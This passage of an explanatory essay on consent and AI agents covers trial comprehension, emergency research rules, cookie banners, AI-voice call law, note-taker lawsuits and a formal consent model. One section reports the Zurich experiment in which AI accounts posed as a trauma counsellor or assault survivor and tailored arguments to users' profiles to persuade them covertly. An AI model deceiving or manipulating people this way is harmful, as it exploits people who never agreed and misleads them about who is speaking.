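|---|---|
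| They could leave at any time | 75.8% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% |
| The trial's risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| The use of a placebo, or dummy treatment | 53.3% |
| Randomisation, the use of chance to decide who gets which treatment | 52.1% |

About a quarter of participants didn't understand that they could leave, and only 54.9% could name at least one risk. Each figure covers one item, so the share who understood all of them was presumably lower.

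The pooled figures are rough, because the studies ranged from 8 to 1,789 people and used different questions. Some tested people immediately and others years later, so forgetting may partly explain why people did poorly at naming risks. But people tested later were not clearly worse at knowing they could leave.

Participants' understanding had not improved in 30 years. Tam and colleagues suggest that it may have reached its limit, that trials may have become harder to explain, or that researchers may not have tried hard enough. Their analysis may also have been too weak to detect an improvement. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), a later review, also describes patients' understanding as limited.

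Asking people whether they understand doesn't reveal much. In *Broad consent in the emergency department*, 95.1% of patients said they generally understood a consent form with several separate parts. But for each part, 9.8% to 16.4% of patients' recollections differed from the nurse's record, mostly because patients left out something they had agreed to. Tam and colleagues found that people did worse on several points when explaining them in their own words than when choosing from a list of answers. An agent that asks "Do you understand?" above a "yes" button would therefore learn little about what the person understood.

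Consent forms are part of the problem. *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) describes them as long, legalistic and written at an 11th-grade level, for readers with the education of a 16- or 17-year-old student. The researchers compared three forms of different lengths by asking 334 healthy people to imagine they were patients. That is a fair test of the wording, but people who have just had a frightening diagnosis may take in less.

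Longer discussions seem to help. Tam and colleagues cite a review that found gains from improved forms and extended discussions but not from multimedia. *Fragmented understanding*, a study of trials in Vietnam, cites another review that found benefits from all three, and from testing people and correcting their mistakes. The findings on multimedia may conflict because its effect depends on the audience. *Comprehension by Caregivers and Adolescents of Clinical Trial Information* describes an experiment in which an explanation on an iPad helped children more than one on paper but made no difference to their parents.

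An agent could easily test people's understanding by asking, for instance, "What will happen to your place if you say yes?" It can also continue a discussion indefinitely, but the other person's patience is limited, and Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that a long discussion with an AI may persuade people to agree.

These figures could mean that many trial participants never validly consented, or that valid consent requires less than full understanding. Either way, they strengthen the case for outside review, because an ethics committee can reject a trial whose risks are unreasonable, even if patients would have signed up without noticing them.

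### Exceptions and the duties that come with them

If a patient is unconscious and urgently needs help, a doctor can treat them without consent. The UK Supreme Court also lets a doctor withhold information about a risk if the doctor reasonably thinks that hearing it would seriously damage the patient's health. But the court warns doctors not to use this exception to stop patients from making choices their doctors dislike.

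Research on unconscious patients is harder to justify, because nobody yet knows whether the treatment works. According to *Research Without Consent* (2003), resuscitation research in the United States had almost stopped for nearly four years when new rules took effect in 1996. The FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) calls the exception it created "narrow". (The FDA is the US Food and Drug Administration.)

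The US federal regulation *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, published in the eCFR, lets a review board approve some trials without patients' consent, such as a test of a drug for people whose hearts have stopped. Existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the new drug must offer a possible direct benefit to the patients themselves. The patients must be unable to consent, there must be too little time to get consent from their representatives, and the researchers must have no reasonable way to identify future patients in advance. The trial must also be impracticable without the exception.

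The researchers must then consult representatives of the community where the trial will take place, and publish its risks beforehand and its results afterwards. A separate committee monitors the data. While the drug could still work, the researchers must try to reach each patient's legal representative and, if feasible, ask for consent. If no representative is available, they must try to find a relative and ask whether the relative objects. The researchers must tell the patient, or someone close to the patient, about the trial as soon as possible, and the person they tell can end the patient's participation without penalty.

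A review board that rejects the trial must put its reasons in writing, and the trial's sponsor must send them to the FDA and any other board considering a similar study. This makes it harder for a sponsor to go from board to board until one approves the trial.

These duties don't amount to consent, because someone who never heard about the public consultation may still wake up enrolled in the trial. The duties are also demanding. In 2003, *Research Without Consent* reported that researchers had used the exception infrequently and had described many obstacles to using it.

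Outside emergencies, a legally authorised representative can decide for a patient who lacks the capacity to decide. The law determines who that is, so researchers can't choose a relative just because they're cooperative. In general, representatives should decide as the patient would have wanted, or in the patient's interests if those wishes are unknown. The Belmont Report adds that anyone who judges a person unable to decide should reconsider that judgement periodically, since people can recover. Under the emergency rule, a relative without legal authority can refuse for the patient but can't consent for them, which adds protection when the patient's wishes are unknown.

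Cluster trials raise a different problem because researchers assign whole hospitals or villages to a treatment. If every nurse on a ward adopts a new handwashing routine, no patient there can opt out of it. The Ottawa Statement (2012), a set of international guidelines, allows a gatekeeper with legitimate authority, such as a hospital director or village leader, to permit a trial that affects the organisation or community, but not to consent for its members. People whom the researchers treat directly, or whose data they collect, must still consent unless an ethics committee waives the requirement. The committee may do so only if the study would be infeasible without a waiver and poses minimal risk. The gym in Bird's case is a similar gatekeeper for its members.

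### The experiment on r/changemyview

To measure how persuasive AI was, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments from November 2024 to March 2025 on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. According to Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, they used dozens of accounts and reviewed the comments before posting them. The Decoder counts 1,783 comments. The AI accounts received 137 "deltas", which users award to comments that change their minds.

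404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the AI invented identities for itself, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers also tailored comments to some users by having a model guess their age, gender and politics from their earlier posts. Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part. Dataconomy's *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI quiet power to persuade* (2025) says that nobody flagged the comments at the time, so users had no chance to refuse.

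A university ethics committee had reviewed the project beforehand. The university said the committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but that this advice was not binding. The forum did not allow undisclosed AI comments. Its moderators also complained that the researchers later switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee.

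The researchers themselves eventually told the moderators about the experiment. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* quotes an email in which they apologised for breaking the rules but called the study "crucial" because the topic mattered so much to society. The moderators made the experiment public on 26 April 2025 and called it "psychological manipulation". Reddit banned the accounts and made legal demands, and its chief legal officer described the researchers' actions as "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

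Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval but gave the principal investigator a warning. According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), the university also promised to review how it assesses such projects, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

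The researchers said that getting consent first was impractical, and they were right that labelling every comment would have ruined a test of covert persuasion. But Hackenburg and colleagues later studied much the same question with paid volunteers who were not told whether a human or an AI was writing. Volunteers may behave differently from people on an ordinary forum, but they know they are taking part in a study. As another option, the moderators noted that OpenAI had used data from the forum without experimenting on its users.

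Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias (2025) write in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* that there is "no question" the Zurich experiment was unethical. The US emergency rule didn't apply, since it covers medical products, but the experiment would have failed most of the rule's conditions because the users were not in danger, the comments were not a treatment, and the researchers could have consulted the moderators beforehand.

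### Telling patients about a diagnostic agent

Patients may not know that software has made a decision about them. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) discusses "autonomous AI diagnostic agents" in sub-Saharan Africa, meaning systems whose results lead to action without requiring a clinician to review them. Some of these systems only classify X-rays, so they are agents in a looser sense than Bird's.

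In Tanzania, clinics use software to look for tuberculosis in chest X-rays because radiologists are scarce. In an early study, the software rated a person with the disease as more likely to have it than a person without it about 84% of the time. Brown and Yamoah say that patients there aren't told that software read their X-ray and have no formal way to ask for a human check. If the software misses a case, the patient may go home untreated and infect others.

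Brown and Yamoah propose "agent-aware informed consent". Patients would be told, in plain words and their own language, that a computer analysed their data, that it works from patterns in other data, and that they can ask for a human review. A health worker could explain this aloud, or a phone app could show a brief notice. Brown and Yamoah also want every system to let patients or clinicians get a human review before anyone acts on the result, and to give explanations suited to the people who receive them.

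Despite its name, much of the first principle concerns notice rather than consent. Under the suggested wording, clinics tell patients what the computer has done with their data and offer them a review, but no chance to refuse the analysis. Brown and Yamoah say elsewhere that patients have a right to refuse it. Clinics could turn the notice into consent by asking patients before taking the X-ray. The right to human review may also be of little use in a clinic that bought the software because it had no radiologist. Brown and Yamoah call their principles hypotheses, and want researchers to test whether human review is feasible where staff are scarce and how much patients already understand.

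### What an AI agent can borrow

The emergency rule is a good model for AI agents because anyone who uses the exception takes on duties. Suppose an AI agent working for the manager of an apartment block detects a burst pipe in a flat while the owner is abroad. The agent could let a plumber in before the water ruins the owner's furniture.

| Duty in US emergency research | Equivalent for the agent |
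|---|---|
| Try to reach the patient's representative while the treatment could still work | Keep phoning the owner until the plumber has to go in |
| If there is no representative, ask a relative whether they object | Phone the owner's emergency contact and ask whether they object |
| Tell the patient as soon as possible | Message the owner at once about who went in and why |
| Let the patient leave the trial without penalty | Let the owner stop any further work without a charge |
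| Keep records for at least three years for the regulator to inspect | Keep records that somebody independent of the manager can inspect |

If the water threatened only the flat below, the agent would need a different justification, because the medical rule requires a possible benefit to the person who can't answer.

Independent review also carries over to AI agents, though not for every action. A committee approves a consent form once, and researchers then use it with hundreds of patients. In the same way, reviewers could approve a type of action and the wording of the request before an agent uses it with thousands of people. The Zurich case suggests that reviewers would need the power to stop a project and would need to be told about any change to its design.

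The conversation with the doctor is much harder to reproduce. Doctors can see when a patient looks confused, and they may know something about the patient, such as blindness in one eye, that makes a small risk important. An agent writing to a stranger usually has neither advantage. It could search for information about the stranger to make its request more relevant, but the stranger may not welcome that, and the Zurich researchers did something similar to make their comments more persuasive.

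Most people consent to a few operations at most in their lives, so it is reasonable to spend half an hour discussing each one to make sure they understand it. Nobody could spend that long on every request from other people's agents. Many of those requests will be much easier to understand than a randomised trial, and a short message may be enough to ask someone to give up their place in a gym class. But if an agent needs a stranger's permission to share that stranger's medical records, a person who has time to explain should probably ask instead.

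## What happened when data collection, calls and recordings came to need consent?

Lawmakers have also required consent for collecting personal data, making automated phone calls and recording conversations. These happen too often to allow a long explanation each time. Software makes many of the requests for consent, so these rules are a better guide than the rules for surgery to what AI agents would face.

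### What European law expects of a yes

Since May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed how organisations use information about identifiable people. Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Article 7 requires the organisation to be able to prove that the person consented. It also requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it, and that a request for consent inside a longer document stand out from the rest. A company that refuses to provide a service unless customers agree to unrelated uses of their data will struggle to show that they agreed freely.

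*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) explains how regulators and courts have interpreted the GDPR's requirements for consent. Visitors to a website must be able to agree to each purpose separately, and the request must name every organisation that will process their data. Neither a pre-ticked box nor continued use of the site counts as consent.

Consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data under the GDPR, so a company can often use data without it, for instance to fulfil a contract. Cookie banners come mostly from an older law, the ePrivacy Directive, which requires consent before a website stores anything non-essential on a visitor's device. Cookies are small files that let a site, or the advertisers on it, recognise a returning browser.

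### Experiments on cookie banners

Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, examined 1,000 consent banners from August 2018, three months after the GDPR took effect. On 95.8% of them, the first screen offered either no choice or only a button to agree. The researchers then tested different banners on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. One design listed purposes, such as analytics and marketing, each with a box that was empty for some visitors and already ticked for others. Cookiebot, which supplies banners to other websites, provided its own figures for comparison.

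| Boxes when the banner appeared | Accepted everything on the German site | Accepted everything on sites using Cookiebot |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.16% of 1,239 people | 5.59% of 1,135,090 |
| Already ticked | 83.55% of 1,380 people | 98.84% of 1,988,681 |

The figures for the German site leave out visitors who ignored the banner or accepted only some purposes.

Most of the people who accepted the ticked boxes evidently would not have ticked them themselves. But the empty boxes don't prove that 99.84% of people considered tracking and rejected it, since many probably clicked whatever would close the banner. People tend to leave defaults alone. If the default is "no", people who don't pay attention keep their privacy and the company loses some data, which is a good reason to require affirmative consent.

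Utz and colleagues did not ask visitors for consent to the experiment, because they expected most people to ignore the request. Anyone who clicked on the banner or stayed for 30 seconds saw an invitation to a survey that mentioned the study, but about 85% of the site's visitors normally left within ten seconds.

Nouwens and colleagues used software to check the 10,000 most popular websites in Britain and found 680 with consent banners from one of five leading suppliers. Only 11.8% of those sites met three minimum conditions: visitors had to take a positive step to consent, rejecting everything had to be as easy as accepting everything, and no optional box could start out ticked. In an experiment with 40 people, removing the reject button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting more detailed choices on that screen lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The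 sample was small, but a much larger experiment by Utz and colleagues also found that banner design had a strong effect.

Designers use the term "dark patterns" for features that steer or trick people in this way. For *Circumvention by design* (2020), Soe, Nordberg and colleagues checked the consent banners of 300 news outlets by hand. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) reports that 297 of them had at least one dark pattern.

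Matte, Bielova and Santos, cited by Nouwens and colleagues, found that 12.3% of 1,426 websites sent a consent signal before the visitor had chosen anything. ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* reports that 56% of websites in Europe kept tracking people even after they had rejected cookies, up from 52% before Google removed a privacy setting in June 2026. The article doesn't explain how the sites were tested, and it relies heavily on the head of a company that sells privacy software.

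Regulators have punished some of this. *Cookiescanner* (2023) mentions a €150 million fine on Google for requiring an extra click to refuse, and Google later gave European users a "reject all" button. But *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 254,000 websites in 31 countries, and only 15% of the banners met the minimum conditions. It found little evidence that fines and official guidance had improved compliance. The choice of banner supplier made more difference, so a regulator might achieve more by making a few suppliers change their templates than by pursuing website owners one at a time. AI agents also come from fairly few developers, whose default settings would affect most of the people their agents deal with.

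### Can anyone answer that many requests?

The American legal scholar Daniel Solove (2013) argues in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* that better notices can't fix a system that leaves people to manage their own privacy. Even a careful and well-informed person deals with too many organisations to assess each one. Harm may also come from combining data that seemed harmless when people shared it. For example, a pharmacy receipt and a phone's location may each reveal little, but together they may show that someone is pregnant. Nobody could have weighed that risk when agreeing to share either one. Solove doesn't want to abolish consent, however, and he calls the problem a dilemma because a law that decides for people also overrides their choices.

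In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that reading privacy policies would take an American internet user about 200 hours a year.

Defenders of consent reply that companies have designed their requests badly, often on purpose. A survey by Utz and colleagues gives this some support. Of 61 people who had clicked on a banner, 44 said they did so because it annoyed them. Asked what would happen if they clicked "Decline", 28 of 94 people expected to lose access to the site, a false belief that a designer could correct with one sentence on the banner. These proportions are rough, because only 110 visitors answered any of the survey. About as many visitors rejected everything when it took five or six extra clicks as when it took one, so some people were willing to take trouble to refuse.

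The reply explains why so many of the agreements were unreliable, but it does less to address the number of requests. Visitors typically took four or five seconds to deal with a simple banner. Someone who visits 20 new sites a day at five seconds each would spend about ten hours a year on banners without reading any of the policies behind them. Repeated requests lead to consent fatigue, where people agree to anything that makes the request go away. Even a fair button would not help with Solove's point about combined data. Singh mentions an alternative from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, setting rules for each context in which people share information. Patients could then rely on rules about what doctors may do with their medical records, without having to negotiate them.

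People could also answer once in their browser, which would pass the answer to every site. An early version, Do Not Track, failed because websites were free to ignore it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed making sites respect such signals, although news media could go on asking. After a refusal, a site would have to wait six months before asking again for the same purpose. The proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree. California has passed a law requiring browsers to offer an opt-out signal from January 2027, but 87% of US sites appear to ignore the signals people already send, according to ITPro's figures.

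### Calls from an artificial voice

The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 is stricter about when a company may ask for consent. Except in emergencies and a few other cases, nobody may call a mobile phone using an artificial or prerecorded voice without the "prior express consent" of the person called. Similar rules protect home lines. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has required written consent for marketing calls. The person called can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly.

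In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a fake of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. The FCC ruled the next month that an AI-generated voice is "artificial" under the Act, with no exception for systems said to be as good as a live person. The ruling could apply even to an AI agent that was only trying to be polite. If Bird's agent had rung the first member's mobile in a synthetic voice to propose a swap, it would have needed the member's consent to make the call. The member might already have consented by supplying the number for messages about bookings. Otherwise, the agent would have had to ask for consent in some other way.

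The consent must also come from the right person. In *Soppet v. Enhanced Recovery Company* (2012), a debt collector had called mobile numbers whose previous holders had consented. A federal appeals court held that only the current subscriber's consent counted. The FCC later set up a database where callers can check whether a number has been reassigned. An AI agent could make the same mistake if it relies on consent recorded for an email address or user account that someone else now uses.

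Regulators and courts have disagreed about how many companies a single act of consent can cover. On some comparison sites, a person who asks for an insurance quote ticks a box that allows calls from hundreds of "marketing partners". In 2023 the FCC adopted a rule that would have required separate consent for each seller. An appeals court struck it down in January 2025, three days before it was due to take effect, ruling that the ordinary meaning of "prior express consent" did not require this. European regulators took nearly the opposite view on cookies, insisting that a consent request name every company involved.

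In June 2025, the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that the FCC's reading of the Telephone Consumer Protection Act does not bind trial courts in private lawsuits, so a judge could in principle disagree with the commission about AI voices.

People who have agreed to calls can withdraw consent by any reasonable means, such as texting "stop", and since April 2025 callers have had to comply within ten business days. The National Do Not Call Registry, with more than 250 million numbers, lets people refuse most sales calls from all callers at once.

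Unwanted calls continue. YouMail, which sells call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received about 53 billion automated calls in 2024. That includes lawful calls, such as pharmacy reminders, so it isn't a count of violations. Many illegal callers hide their numbers or operate abroad, so a $500 claim doesn't deter them. A company with an office and a bank account in the US has much more reason to keep proof of consent. Businesses also complain that lawyers use the Act to punish harmless mistakes, which is a risk of setting fixed damages for each call.

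### Other people's note-takers

AI note-takers are the closest existing case of an agent that needs agreement from people other than its user. They join or listen to online meetings and transcribe what everyone says. US federal law generally allows a recording if one party to the conversation consents. Some states, including California, require everyone's consent, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* explains.

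In February 2025, Justin Brewer of California, who had no Otter account, joined a Zoom meeting where another participant was using Otter.ai's note-taker. According to his complaint, *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025), the note-taker asked the host for permission if the host was not an Otter customer, but did not ask the other participants. If the host was a customer who had linked the relevant accounts, the note-taker could join without asking anybody. A setting to notify people before the meeting was off by default, and only the host could stop the note-taker once it had joined. Brewer's lawyers point out that a rival, Read.ai, lets any participant stop the recording.

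Otter thus had its customer's delegation and sometimes the host's permission, much as Bird's agent might have had permission from Bird and the gym. It left its customers to get everyone else's consent, telling them in its privacy policy to "make sure" they had the necessary permissions. A customer who forgot, or found it awkward to ask, would still get the transcript. Otter also said in the policy that it trained its AI on recordings and transcripts, so a participant who was happy for a colleague to have notes might still have objected to that use.

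The court combined Brewer's case with three others. On 13 August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee refused to dismiss the main claims under federal, Californian and Illinois law. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that she dismissed the computer-hacking claims and some narrower privacy claims but let the plaintiffs amend them. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that the judge decided only that the plaintiffs had alleged enough to continue, and nobody has yet proved what Otter did. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) less carefully describes the court as finding that Otter had acted as an eavesdropper.

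### Whose tool is it?

Otter argued that its note-taker was an invited participant, working as the host's recording device. National Law Review's *Invited Participant or Third-Party Eavesdropper* explains that this argument had succeeded in an earlier case, where a software company acted only as an extension of its client. Otter, by contrast, allegedly kept the recordings and used them to improve its own products. An agent's status therefore depended on who benefited from its work, and an invitation from one side was not enough.

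Some courts go further and treat a company as a third party if it is merely able to use the data, so a developer needs the other side's consent even if it has never used the data for itself. Goodwin (2025) describes a ruling against Google over an AI service that listened to calls between businesses and their customers. Google said that it did not train its AI on the calls, but the judge let the case proceed and discussed how courts are split over this test.

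Federal law normally lets note-takers record with one person's consent, unless the recording is made in order to commit a crime or another legal wrong. In *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026), written the day before the Otter decision, Barnes & Thornburg expected this exception to be hard to use, because the wrongful purpose must go beyond the recording itself. Otter said its purpose was simply commercial, but the judge replied that "committing a tort and seeking a profit are not mutually exclusive" and let the federal claim continue.

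Meeting participants can at least see Otter's note-taker in the participant list. Granola, a rival, takes the sound straight from its user's computer, so nothing appears on anyone else's screen. A lawsuit filed in July 2026 quotes its website: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." Granola's users can switch on a chat message or a watermark, but both are off by default. Bleicher and Landis (2026) note in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* that customers on certain plans can opt out of having their meetings used to improve Granola's AI, but the other people in those meetings, who have no account, can't.

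Bleicher and Landis also describe a woman who called a Chipotle restaurant and reached an AI voice agent made by SoundHound. She heard that the call "will be recorded", but she argues in her lawsuit that this did not tell her another company would receive her words and use them for its own purposes. If she is right, a caller who stays on the line has agreed only to be recorded. The claim is untested, but it fits the ordinary idea that consent to one thing does not cover everything else.

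All-party consent can also protect people who don't deserve it. In February 2025, an engineering firm in New Jersey dismissed a scientist, Lindsay Waninger, in an online meeting. After she left, the Fireflies note-taker kept transcribing, and it later sent her the transcript. According to Clifford Chance, one of her colleagues had said they hoped her replacement would be a "relatively strapping young man". She is now suing for sex discrimination. Her colleagues had a fair claim to know that the note-taker was still transcribing, but if it had needed their fresh consent, they could have kept the remark out of the record, which would have left her worse off.

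Nobody seems to have measured how often note-takers get everyone's consent, so most of the evidence comes from lawsuits, which enforce consent unevenly. In the Otter case, a plaintiff who described a call with a medical professional could pursue a claim for recording a confidential conversation, but two who called their conversations only "private" or "sensitive" could not. To defend their privacy in court, those two would have to reveal something about what they had said. In another case, a judge dismissed a complaint about Google's Gemini reading people's messages because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information it had accessed. The judge also saw no need to order Google to stop, since the plaintiffs could switch the feature off themselves. The plaintiffs have since filed a new version of the complaint.

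### Which requests meant something

| | Cookies in the EU | Artificial-voice calls in the US | Meetings in all-party states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of asking | Almost nothing for the site, several seconds for the visitor | High, because the caller needs consent before dialling | A short question, but everyone has to hear it and answer |
| Ease of refusing | Often harder than accepting | Doing nothing is enough, and "stop" works later | People may have to object in front of colleagues or leave |
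| Enforcement | Mostly regulators, who can't check every site | The person called can sue for a fixed sum | The person recorded can sue, if they find out |

The regimes differ in too many ways to say which feature had the most effect. Still, the banner experiments give good evidence that consent means more when the boxes start unticked and refusing is as easy as accepting. It also seems to help if asking places some burden on the asker. A website loses nothing by showing its banner to everybody, including people who will never agree, and an AI agent could send out requests just as freely. A caller that must first get consent through another channel has a reason to approach only people who might want to hear from it.

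Enforcement depends heavily on whether people can tell that something has happened to them. People notice a ringing phone, but most website visitors can't tell whether a site respected their answer about cookies, and Granola's users can easily keep others from noticing that the app is in use. Fixed damages help once a person finds out, because few people would sue if they had to prove how much harm one call or recording had done. Illinois sets damages of $1,000 for a careless breach of its law on voiceprints and similar data, and $5,000 for an intentional one, according to National Law Review's *When AI Takes Notes*.

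Differences in power affect consent most in meetings. PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026) reports that corporate lawyers have begun ejecting AI note-takers before meetings start. A junior employee is less likely to object to one that their manager has brought. The note-taker could make objecting easier by asking each person privately, asking separately about AI training, and not revealing who refused. It would have to ask latecomers the same questions. If one person said no, somebody could take notes by hand, so a veto would burden the others much less than it would among the thousand landowners of Guidacres.

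## Can an agent work out when to ask, and for what?

A note-taker needs to ask much the same question at every meeting, so its developer can write the question in advance. An agent with a broad task has no prewritten question to rely on. OpenClaw's developers presumably never planned for it to cancel strangers' gym bookings, so Bird's agent would have had to notice for itself that the cancellation needed consent, work out whose, and decide what to ask for.

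Apeiron and colleagues turned those steps into a procedure that software could follow. In their model, an agent needs consent before it uses or changes anything within another person's "sovereignty", which covers the person's body, property and knowledge, as far as legal or moral rights protect them.

### The parts of a consent

The model records each consent as a list of five items:

$$\langle G, R, N, g_R, t \rangle$$

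*G* is the giver, *R* is the receiver, *N* is the set of norms they have agreed on, *g<sub>R</sub>* is the receiver's stated goal, and *t* is the action that needs consent. The action has two parts, its effects and the resource it uses or changes. Changing any of the five items makes it a different consent. If a man borrows a friend's car to move house, the friend's consent doesn't cover driving it to the beach or letting his brother use it.

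The agreed norms normally include an authorisation and a commitment. The authorisation permits the action under the condition

$$c = c_{det} \wedge \neg c_{exp}$$

which means that the start condition (*c<sub>det</sub>*) has come true and the expiry condition (*c<sub>exp</sub>*) has not. The friend might lend the car from Friday until the last box is in the new house. The commitment obliges the receiver to achieve the stated goal after using the permission, so once the man takes the car he has to move his things. The two of them can add other norms, such as a ban on parking in a dangerous street. Someone who offers permission unprompted can leave the commitment out.

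Permission doesn't usually oblige the person who receives it to achieve their purpose. If the new landlord cancels the lease while he is driving over, the man hasn't misused the car, but he would be recorded as having broken a commitment. Apeiron and colleagues include the commitment so that receivers are encouraged to state a purpose, and a stated purpose does give the car's owner something to check afterwards.

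### Scanning a photograph and storing a face

The main example is Facebook's Tag Suggestions, a feature that scanned users' photos and suggested who was in them. Facebook allegedly stored biometric data from the scans without consent, which an Illinois law forbids.

In the model's version, Facebook starts with no right to scan a user's photo, store biometric data from it or delete her account. The user then consents to scanning. Her consent takes effect when she uploads the photo and ends if she deletes her account, and Facebook commits to suggesting a tag after the scan. The consent lifts the ban on scanning but not the ban on storing biometric data, so Facebook breaks the rules if it stores any.

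Facebook's software could reach the same conclusion by running four algorithms:

1. **Find who must consent.** The agent looks up who owns the resource. It need not ask if its own side is the owner, or if the owner has already authorised the action.
2. **Ask.** The agent states its goal and negotiates with the owner. It then records the norms they agreed on, or the fact that they didn't agree.
3. **Decide.** Before acting, the agent runs the first two steps and goes ahead only if it needs nobody's consent or has obtained it.
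4. **Monitor.** The agent checks each active consent against what has happened since, and updates its state.

A consent can be in any of seven states.

| State | When it applies | In the Facebook example |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating | The two sides are discussing terms | Facebook asks to scan the photo and collect biometric data |
| Deferred | They fail to agree | The user allows only scanning, and Facebook rejects that limit |
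| Active | They agree | Facebook accepts the limit |
| Unrealised | The permission expires before the receiver acts | The user deletes her account before the scan |
| Renegotiate | Either side withdraws | The user changes her settings before the scan |
| Honoured | The receiver has kept every agreed norm | Facebook scans the photo, suggests a tag and stores no biometric data |
| Violated | The receiver has broken an agreed norm | Facebook scans the photo but suggests no tag |

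Every state except negotiating and active is final, so a user who withdraws and then changes her mind has to start a new consent.

The algorithms would need repairs before anyone relied on them. The commitment has no deadline, so a monitor that ran between the scan and the suggestion would record a violation. The monitor also checks only the norms in the agreement, and the ban on storing biometric data is a general rule outside it. If Facebook scanned the photo, suggested a tag and secretly kept the data, the monitor would record the consent as honoured unless the user had written the ban into it. A developer should check every action against both the agreement and the general rules.

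In this example, whom the agent asks also depends on the list of owners. The photo belongs to the user who uploaded it, so the first algorithm identifies her as the person to ask. But the face Facebook wants to identify may be her friend's, and under the Illinois law people control their own biometric data. The agent would ask the friend only if somebody had listed the friend's face as a separate resource.

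Apeiron and colleagues did not build the consent model into a working system or study how people would use it. A master's thesis from Utrecht, *Operationalizing Consent as an Abstraction for Responsible Autonomy in Sociotechnical Systems*, simulated the model with three kinds of agent that shared resources and differed in how sensitive they were to consent. The thesis also tested language models and concluded that they could reason about the consent model. Simulations can show whether the rules fit together, but not whether people would agree with the results. In *Responsible Autonomy for Hybrid Intelligence*, Apeiron (2025) planned a user study to compare the model's results with people's expectations.

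### Who owns a place on the waiting list?

Bird's agent could follow the same steps. The action is cancelling the first member's place, and the resource is that place. If the records list the first member as its owner, the agent must ask them and stop if they refuse. It doesn't have to ask the other members, because the action uses nothing that belongs to them. The model is therefore a form of the entitlement version of the consent requirement.

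Suppose the agent offers the member Bird's confirmed place next week in exchange. The authorisation could start once the gym has put next week's place in the member's name, and expire when today's class begins. The commitment is less useful because it obliges Bird's side to achieve its own stated goal of moving Bird up the list, which the member has no reason to care about. Anything the member wants in return has to go into the start condition or an extra norm. Otherwise the agent could produce a complete consent record under which the member is owed nothing.

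The algorithm also sets no time limit on the negotiation, so a member who never replied could leave it open indefinitely. To meet an affirmative standard, the agent would need a deadline after which it treated silence as a refusal.

A bigger difficulty is that the gym also has a say, because it runs the list and may not allow swaps. Apeiron and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that each resource has one owner. If the records name the member as the owner, the agent could break the gym's rules with the member's consent. If they name the gym, the agent could remove the member with only the gym's consent.

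A developer could get around this by listing the place as the member's and the booking system as the gym's. An action in the model has only one resource, so the agent would have to treat the cancellation as two actions and go ahead only if it had consent for both. That works while both owners agree, but the model has no rule for what the agent should do if the gym withdraws its permission just after the member has given up the place. Apeiron lists shared resources and consent from several people as future work, giving the example of a group photo whose subjects disagree about posting it.

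### The waiter and the greeting card

The model requires a visible act of consent for every use of somebody else's property, but in daily life people mostly do without one. Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions are the Norm*, looked at how robots might handle this. They borrowed their categories from American tort law, which deals with wrongs such as trespass and battery.

Actual consent is a person's real willingness, which they may express in words or actions. A restaurant customer who pushes her plate away has probably consented to the waiter taking it. Apparent consent exists when she isn't willing but the waiter reasonably believes she is. Presumed consent applies when someone knows a person hasn't agreed but reasonably believes they would if asked, as when somebody pushes a child out of the path of a car. The law also has constructive consent, a controversial category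 that permits some minor acts even over a person's objections. A police officer may rely on it to keep a driver waiting at the scene of an accident.

Sarathy and colleagues also discuss reluctant consent. In their example, a taxi driver takes an unusual route through a part of town that reminds his passenger of an old trauma, and she says nothing. The driver might have a legal defence, but if he notices her closing her eyes, he ought to offer another route.

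A robot waiter would have to read many such signs. If a customer holds a palm over her glass and says "not yet", she has refused wine for now, and the robot can ask again later. If she says "no", it probably shouldn't ask again. She might also agree only to a particular wine. A robot that treated all three answers as yes or no would annoy her. Taking her plate while she was still eating would spoil the meal, even if the robot was charming.

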